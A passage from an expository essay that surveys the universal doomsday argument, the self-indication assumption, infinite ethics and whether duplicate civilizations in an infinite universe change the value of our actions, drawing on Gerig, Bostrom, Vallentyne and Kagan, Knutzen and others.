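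The result depends on the prior. Gerig and colleagues begin by treating all values of f between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which makes the chance of long survival 1/2 before we consider D. Afterward it is

1/ln R − 1/(R − 1),

or about 7 percent if R is a million. The classic argument would reduce the same even chance to about one in a million. The difference arises because the classic argument in effect allows only two possibilities, that all civilizations survive or that none do. With a uniform prior, f can also be 0.1 or 0.01. These values fit our early position much better than f = 1 does, and they still leave us some chance.

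Other priors give much lower chances of survival. If civilizations face five independent threats, and we consider every survival rate equally likely for each one, our chance is 1/32 before we consider D. The formula in *Universal Doomsday* lowers it to about one in 5,000 if R is a million. Gerig and colleagues also consider an unknown number of threats, each of which destroys half of the civilizations that face it. In one version, our confidence that there are N threats falls off like a bell curve, and in another it falls by a quarter with each further threat. Both versions can be set up so that we expect about three threats and start with roughly a 40 percent chance of survival. (For the second version the paper prints 0.8, but its formula gives 0.4.) If R is a billion, our chance drops to about 2 percent in the first version and to four in a million in the second.

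The two cases differ so much because the second prior gives more probability to universes with very many threats. Under that prior, each further threat halves the share of survivors but lowers the prior probability by only a quarter, so the evidence from D can make extremely dangerous universes the most probable. More generally, the argument has force when we give a tiny value of f a probability much larger than f itself. For example, if we think there is one chance in a million that only a billionth of civilizations become long-lived, our own chance of becoming long-lived is at most about one in a thousand, provided that R is well above a billion.

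We have no observations of other civilizations from which to choose a prior, and reasonable choices differ by a factor of thousands, so the 7 percent is not a forecast. The model also allows only two sizes of civilization, which Gerig and colleagues defend by arguing that a civilization either stays on its home planet or spreads and becomes enormous. Their more robust result is that the universal argument need not make doom nearly certain, whereas the classic argument does in almost all circumstances.

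### The self-indication assumption

The argument disappears if we adopt the self-indication assumption, under which our own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. A universe with a fraction f of long-lived civilizations has 1 + f(R − 1) times as many people per civilization as one where all are short-lived. If we multiply our prior confidence in f by this factor, it exactly cancels P(D|f), so our early position leaves our beliefs about f unchanged. With a uniform prior, our chance of long survival stays at 1/2.

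The best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two remaining theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are preparing an experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother because, by that assumption, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Many people find this absurd. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin say they disagree among themselves about the assumption, and they calculate what follows without it.

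Gerig takes an intermediate position. He imagines that each actual person is a random draw from a large but finite pool of possible people. More draws make your existence more likely, but its probability cannot exceed 1. Neal makes a similar point in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*: once a universe is large enough that it almost certainly contains someone with your memories, making it larger gives it no further support. Gerig concludes that an infinite universe restores the doomsday argument. You were bound to exist whether f is high or low, so your existence is no evidence for a high f, while your early position is still evidence against it.

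The disagreement is about whether the number of people in your situation matters, or only whether there is at least one. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, argue that the number matters. They would weight each possible universe by how many observers it contains in exactly your state of mind, counted moment by moment. If that state includes knowing that you were born early, each civilization supplies the same number of matching observers whatever f is, so the doomsday argument does not apply. But in an infinite universe the numbers being compared are both infinite, so this comparison also needs a measure, and Azhar and colleagues leave that problem aside.

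Some philosophers doubt that there is a right way to distribute confidence among the places where you might be. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no such distribution is rationally compelling, and that in practical cases such as betting it only reflects the bettor's goals. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) suggests that probabilities in the cosmological multiverse face the same difficulty. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider giving some locations more credence than others, which would let us discount the possibility that we are Boltzmann brains, but they find that this leads to puzzles about when to trust known chances. If the skeptics are right, the doomsday argument and its cancellation both depend on a distribution that reason does not require.

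### Dangers to us and dangers to everyone

Knobe and colleagues use asteroids to illustrate which dangers should worry us more if we accept the universal argument. The orbit of a particular asteroid is an accident of our own solar system and is not evidence about how long civilizations last elsewhere, so the argument gives us no reason to think a collision course more likely than astronomers estimate. But the total number of asteroids probably depends on how solar systems form in general. If that process leaves a great many asteroids, civilizations everywhere tend to die sooner, and our early position is evidence for such a universe. We should therefore be more concerned that many asteroids remain undetected than about the path of any particular one.

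Likewise, the argument gives us reason to suspect that explosions of nearby stars are deadlier to life than we believe, but no extra reason to fear that a specific nearby star will explode.

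## What the copies imply about the value of our actions

### A message to later civilizations

Our civilization will almost certainly die out, because the stars will burn out and other sources of energy will fail. In *Many worlds in one*, Garriga and Vilenkin consider whether we could leave a legacy by sending messages in durable containers into new inflating regions that might form inside our island universe. Civilizations that arose there could read the messages and send messages of their own, so our knowledge would pass down an endless tree of civilizations.

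Garriga and Vilenkin conclude that sending a message would be pointless, and they credit the physicist David Deutsch with the main step of the argument. If the laws of physics allow someone to receive our message, infinitely many civilizations receive one just like it whether or not we send ours. A finite number of extra messages does not raise the chance of receiving one. Some messages form through random fluctuations, though nonsense forms far more often.

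Deutsch's example combines two challenges to the value of what we do. The first is that adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged, which would be a problem in any universe with infinitely many people, even if no two were alike. The second is that whatever we decide, the alternative happens elsewhere. This challenge depends on there being duplicates.

### The total cannot change

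Many moral theories hold that an act is better the more it adds to the total happiness in the world. Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that an infinite universe threatens such theories with "infinitarian paralysis". Suppose that, for some fixed ε > 0, infinitely many lives each have a value of at least ε and infinitely many others each have a value of −ε or less. The total good and the total bad are then both infinite, and nothing we can do, including preventing or committing a genocide, changes either total.

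A huge but finite universe does not have this problem. If a hundred thousand other planets had suffered holocausts, ours would still have added millions of deaths to the total. Switching from totals to averages doesn't solve the problem in an infinite universe, because adding one happy person to infinitely many doesn't change the average. The problem also affects non-utilitarians who care about rights and promises but think the total amount of well-being matters too. They lose the part of their moral guidance that depends on that total.

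Doubting that the universe is infinite does not solve the problem. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, supposes that you are 99.99 percent sure that an act has the finite value k, but allow a 0.01 percent chance that its value is ∞ − ∞. Its expected value is 0.9999k + 0.0001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined. Bostrom considers a rule under which we focus on the possibility that the universe is finite, since our acts would make no difference to the total value of an infinite one. But then genocide would be wrong only because of a small chance that the universe is finite, which can hardly be the real reason.

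### Comparing worlds place by place

In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a way to compare infinite worlds without calculating their totals. They start with two worlds that have the same locations, which may be people or places and times. In Bostrom's restatement, one world is better if we can add locations to any finite set until that world has the higher sum, and it keeps the higher sum however many more we add. For example, suppose one world has the values 2, 2, 2, 2, ... and another has 1, 3, 1, 1, .... The second world is better at one location, but the first has the higher sum over any three or more locations, so the first is better.

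Now suppose you can help one person and so raise her well-being by one unit. Let S(r) be the total well-being within a distance r of some point if you do not help, and V(r) the volume of that region. If you do help, the total within the region is

S(r) + 1

once r is large enough to include her. The sum over the whole universe is infinite or undefined either way. The average rises by only 1/V(r), which shrinks to zero as r grows, so the long-run average is also the same. But the difference between the two sums is exactly one unit for every large region. By Vallentyne and Kagan's rule, the world in which you help is better.

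In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson calls a related method expansionism. It ranks one world above another if, whatever point we start from, the first has the higher total value in every sufficiently large region of space and time around that point. Expansionism also favors helping, and it can compare worlds that differ in infinitely many places. In an example from Vallentyne and Kagan, one world has an endless row of happy lives at a single time, and another has such a row at every later time. If we draw the lives as points on a grid, then within a distance of 10 from a point on the single row, the first world has 21 lives and the second has 148. The gap keeps growing with distance, so expansionism ranks the second world higher.

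This extra power creates a problem. Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms, where the guests' well-being runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ... in order of room number. In a second version it runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, .... A method that relies on the order of the rooms ranks the first version higher. Yet both versions have infinitely many guests at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so the guests could turn one into the other by swapping rooms. The method therefore implies that the hotel could become better or worse without any guest's life changing. We can still say that helping one person makes the world better without accepting this implication, because Vallentyne and Kagan's simpler rule covers that case and ignores order.

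Vallentyne (2001) explains in *Infinite time* that even the simpler rule conflicts with the idea that rearranging the same values makes no difference. Suppose the values are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and we raise the first 0 to 1, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Someone has gained and nobody has lost. But we could have reached the same sequence by rearranging the old values, since each sequence contains infinitely many 0s and 1s. So we must give up either the principle that a world is better if someone gains and nobody loses, or the principle that rearranging infinitely many values never matters. It is more reasonable to give up the second, because otherwise curing a sick child would not improve the world.

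Relativity causes a further difficulty for expansionism. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how far apart events are in time, so they draw different expanding regions and may rank the same two worlds differently. Wilkinson modifies the method to remove this disagreement. The difficulty does not affect the case of helping one person, because every observer's regions eventually include that person.

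### What we can ignore

Bostrom also objects that Vallentyne and Kagan only rank worlds, without saying *how much* better one world is than another. We need to know this when we are unsure what our acts will lead to. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, provide a rule for such cases. For each location, they multiply each value it might have by how much more likely that value is under one option than the other, then add up the results. Suppose one option is certain to give somebody one unit of well-being, while another has a one-in-ten chance of giving somebody 20 units. All other locations have the same prospects under both options and contribute zero, so the second option is better, with two expected units against one.

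If our acts make a foreseeable difference only within a finite part of the universe, this rule lets us reason as if that part were all that existed. Physics suggests that we are nearly in this situation, because no influence travels faster than light and the stars will eventually burn out.

Schwitzgebel argues that our influence may have no end. If you raise your hand, you deflect particles of light, some of which escape into space and disturb other particles. If time is infinite and new galaxies form by chance, one of these disturbances may eventually trigger a detector and lead to a scientist winning a prize. Almost everything you do would then have infinitely many good and bad effects, and we could not use their total to decide whether it is better to give money to charity or to use it to burn down a neighbor's house. He adds that we can't simply cancel the distant effects of one act against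 those of the other, because the usual rules of subtraction fail for infinite series.

Tarsney and Wilkinson's rule compares options one location at a time, rather than subtracting one infinite total from another. A location makes a difference only if our evidence makes some outcome there more likely under one option than under the other. Our evidence doesn't do this for chance events in the remote future, so each of them contributes zero. We can use the rule to judge which act is better given what we know, but not which will actually turn out better. Schwitzgebel points out that when Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, compares actual outcomes in a similar case, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative infinity.

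The rule is least helpful for decisions that affect humanity's long-term survival. Our descendants might learn to create new universes or to run infinitely many simulated minds, so anything that makes humanity more likely to survive would slightly raise the probability of infinitely many future lives. If all of these lives would be good, the rule ranks even a slight increase in that probability above any finite benefit. If some would be good and others bad, their total value may depend on the order in which we add them up, and then the rule gives no answer.

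### Every alternative happens anyway

Knutzen, in *Every History* (2024), assumes for the sake of argument that some method of comparing infinite worlds works, and raises a different problem. The argument has two premises:

1. The universe contains every physically possible finite history.
2. Nothing we ever do affects which of these histories are actual.

Knutzen concludes that nothing we do affects the moral quality of the world as a whole.

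Premise 1 is stronger than the argument requires. Near-duplicates would do as well as exact ones, and some of the possible histories, say 5 percent, could be missing. The argument requires only that whenever you choose between two options, some of your duplicates take the other one. Knutzen restricts this to options that are "live" for you, since there may be things nobody with your character would ever do. Gavrilo Princip's assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand led to the First World War. It was apparently a live choice for Princip, so elsewhere a duplicate of his spares the archduke's duplicate, and that war never occurs.

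To support premise 2, Knutzen imagines that you can help someone called Ayumi with little sacrifice. Suppose your duplicates help hers two-thirds of the time. The laws of physics determine that proportion, and your choice does not change it. If you refuse, Ayumi is worse off, but the proportions of histories in which your duplicates help and in which they refuse stay the same.

Knutzen draws three conclusions. First, our lives are insignificant on the scale of the universe, though they matter as much as ever to the people around us and can still be full of meaning. Second, a duty to promote value has to mean promoting it "around here", which could include everything we can affect. Third, impersonal consequentialism, the view that we should bring about the best results as judged from no particular place in the universe, faces a serious challenge. Knutzen asks why it should matter, from that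 standpoint, whether you are in a history where Ayumi gets help or in one where she doesn't.

Knutzen answers that ethics needs a "view from here". We may owe Ayumi help because she is a person in need, rather than because helping raises the value of the universe. Slavery is wrong for a similar reason, however many slaves there are elsewhere. We also have special reasons to care about our own families and projects. Consequentialists could adopt a local standpoint too, and judge acts by how things go in the agent's own history. Knutzen does not consider the challenge decisive, since every moral theory has difficulties.

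The argument's weak point is the phrase "which histories are actual". Your choice affects what happens in a particular history, even though it doesn't affect which *kinds* of history occur. If you refuse to help, Ayumi suffers, and none of her duplicates gains anything to make up for it. To conclude from premise 2 that the world is no worse, we must also assume that its moral quality depends only on which kinds of history occur and in what proportions.

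That addition resembles the principle that rearranging the same values makes no difference. Anyone who accepts it must deny that the world is better when one person gains and nobody loses. Knutzen allows for the sake of argument that some principle favoring such gains may be true, and in that case the world is better if you help. An impersonal consequentialist can then explain why Ayumi matters. She would lose something if you refused, and being impartial means giving her the same weight as everyone else. It does not mean treating her as replaceable by a stranger who resembles her.

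Knutzen also describes our choices as "self-locating", as if they placed us in one of a fixed set of histories. But refusing to help Ayumi would have changed events here. It would not have moved you to another region where someone else refused, or changed events there. Knobe and colleagues likewise hold that what you do can make the universe better. They contrast this with modal realism, in which the collection of all possible worlds is the same whatever anyone does.

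Knutzen's argument does show that we cannot change how common each kind of history is, so someone who hoped to make kindness more common in the universe would have to give up that goal.

### Which concerns survive

Knobe and colleagues approach the question by asking what a person cares about. Some concerns are about oneself. If you want to go jogging, you want to go yourself, and it doesn't help you that infinitely many people just like you are out running.

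Concern for particular people survives for the same reason. A father who hears his daughter crying runs to comfort her. Even if he believes that infinitely many identical girls are crying for identical reasons, he doesn't feel that he is helping only a tiny part of a vast population, because he wants to comfort *her*, and he can. Similarly, wanting the particular civilization that finds our container to learn from us could give us a reason to send the message in Deutsch's example, even if others have received the same text.

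The copies pose a greater problem for people who care about totals. Someone might give money to a conservation group to increase the number of goldfinches in the world, but if there are already infinitely many, the number can't go up. Knobe and colleagues ask whether such a donor really needs the total to increase. It may be enough to add some goldfinches without taking any away, or to have more of them nearby. They suggest that utilitarians adopt a modified principle like Vallentyne and Kagan's, under which you act rightly if you make some finite group of people happier on the whole and affect nobody else.

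The copies undermine the value of uniqueness most. A collector may prize a painting because nothing else in the world is like it, and a scientist may take pride in being the only person ever to have had an insight. Both beliefs are false if Garriga and Vilenkin are right. Knobe and colleagues wonder whether it would be enough for the painting to be the only one of its kind within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs (a parsec is a little over three light-years). The nearest copy of our O-region is vastly farther away than that, so the copies would matter little to a collector who settled for local uniqueness.

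The same distinctions apply to human extinction. If we want to prevent a nuclear war because we value the people and institutions on Earth, the survival of other civilizations like ours is no comfort. But if we fear that the universe would never again contain anything like the human race, we are mistaken. We might also oppose extinction because it would prevent a great many good lives. The total value of the universe would be the same without those lives, but according to expansionism, their loss would still make the world worse. Knobe and colleagues think our actual concern mixes several of these motives, so they leave open how far it should change.

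Knutzen cites two philosophers whose reasons for preserving humanity do not depend on improving the universe. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself and that preserving it is the right response to that value. Samuel Scheffler stresses our attachment to humanity and the ties between its future and our own projects. Scheffler's reasons clearly concern the people and traditions here, so copies elsewhere do not weaken them. Frick's reasons are just as secure if "humanity" means this particular population, but less so if it means a kind of being, because that kind would survive elsewhere.

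### Whether repetition adds value

So far we have assumed that a good life is worth just as much if an identical one exists elsewhere. Schwitzgebel examines this assumption by imagining a universe that begins, runs its course and collapses, whether once, twice or infinitely often, with exactly the same events each time. He lists four views about the value of a second run: it adds nothing, adds as much as the first, adds something but less than the first, or makes the whole worse.

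Schwitzgebel defends the value of repetition with a story about a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, and each time it enjoys the same stones and the same other fish as if they were new. If we stopped the goldfish and explained this, it would still want to carry on, and stopping it would harm it. Schwitzgebel infers that a good experience remains worth having however often it has happened before. He allows that the first occurrence may have special value, so later ones may add less. As long as the added value doesn't shrink toward zero, endless repetition has infinite value. He therefore thinks we should welcome an infinite universe full of duplicates.

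The goldfish is a better argument that repetition can add something than that the universe needs more copies. Stopping the fish deprives an existing animal of something it wants, whereas nobody is deprived if a duplicate of you never comes into existence. Even so, the story weakens the case that Ayumi's fate makes no difference. Her relief is worth as much to her as it would be if she had no duplicates, so a history in which she gets help isn't redundant just because the same events happen in another.

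### When your duplicates are choosing too

Your choice may also be evidence of what your duplicates will do. Knobe and colleagues raise this in a footnote about their novelist, who is deciding whether to write or watch television. If he decides to write, most of the people exactly like him will very probably write too. He does not *cause* them to write, since they are much too far away.

Two theories of rational choice treat this connection differently. Under causal decision theory, you should consider only what your act would bring about, so the novelist should ignore his duplicates. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, so his duplicates' likely choices matter. Knobe and colleagues assume some version of the causal theory without arguing for it.

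In Ayumi's case, suppose you do not know what fraction of your duplicates help, and you consider every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. If you treat your own choice as one random sample, you should expect two-thirds of them to help if you help, and only one-third if you refuse. On the evidential theory, helping is therefore good news about infinitely many people in need. If you already knew the fraction from physics, your choice would give you no further evidence about it.

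Bostrom uses this connection in one of his proposals for avoiding paralysis. A single act cannot change the average amount of value in each region of an infinite universe, but the combined acts of all your duplicates can. If you save a drowning child, you have evidence that your duplicates are saving children too, so you should expect a higher average than if you had walked away. The evidential theory also undermines Deutsch's argument, which concerns a finite number of messages, because our decision to send one would be evidence that infinitely many civilizations like ours do the same.

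Causal and evidential decision theory can recommend different acts when you care more about your own comfort than about a stranger's. On the causal theory, you weigh a quiet evening at home against the needs of the one person you could help. On the evidential theory, you may have to weigh it against the needs of infinitely many strangers whom your duplicates could help.

The choice of decision theory also affects whether we can ignore the rest of the universe. Wilkinson notes that if inflation is right, we may be able to affect only a finite volume, so we might never have to compare infinitely many changes under causal decision theory. We could still have to under evidential decision theory, because our choices are evidence about infinitely many places that we cannot affect. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that even a small degree of belief in the evidential theory might be enough to make those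 places relevant, if we treat uncertainty about decision theories like uncertainty about facts.
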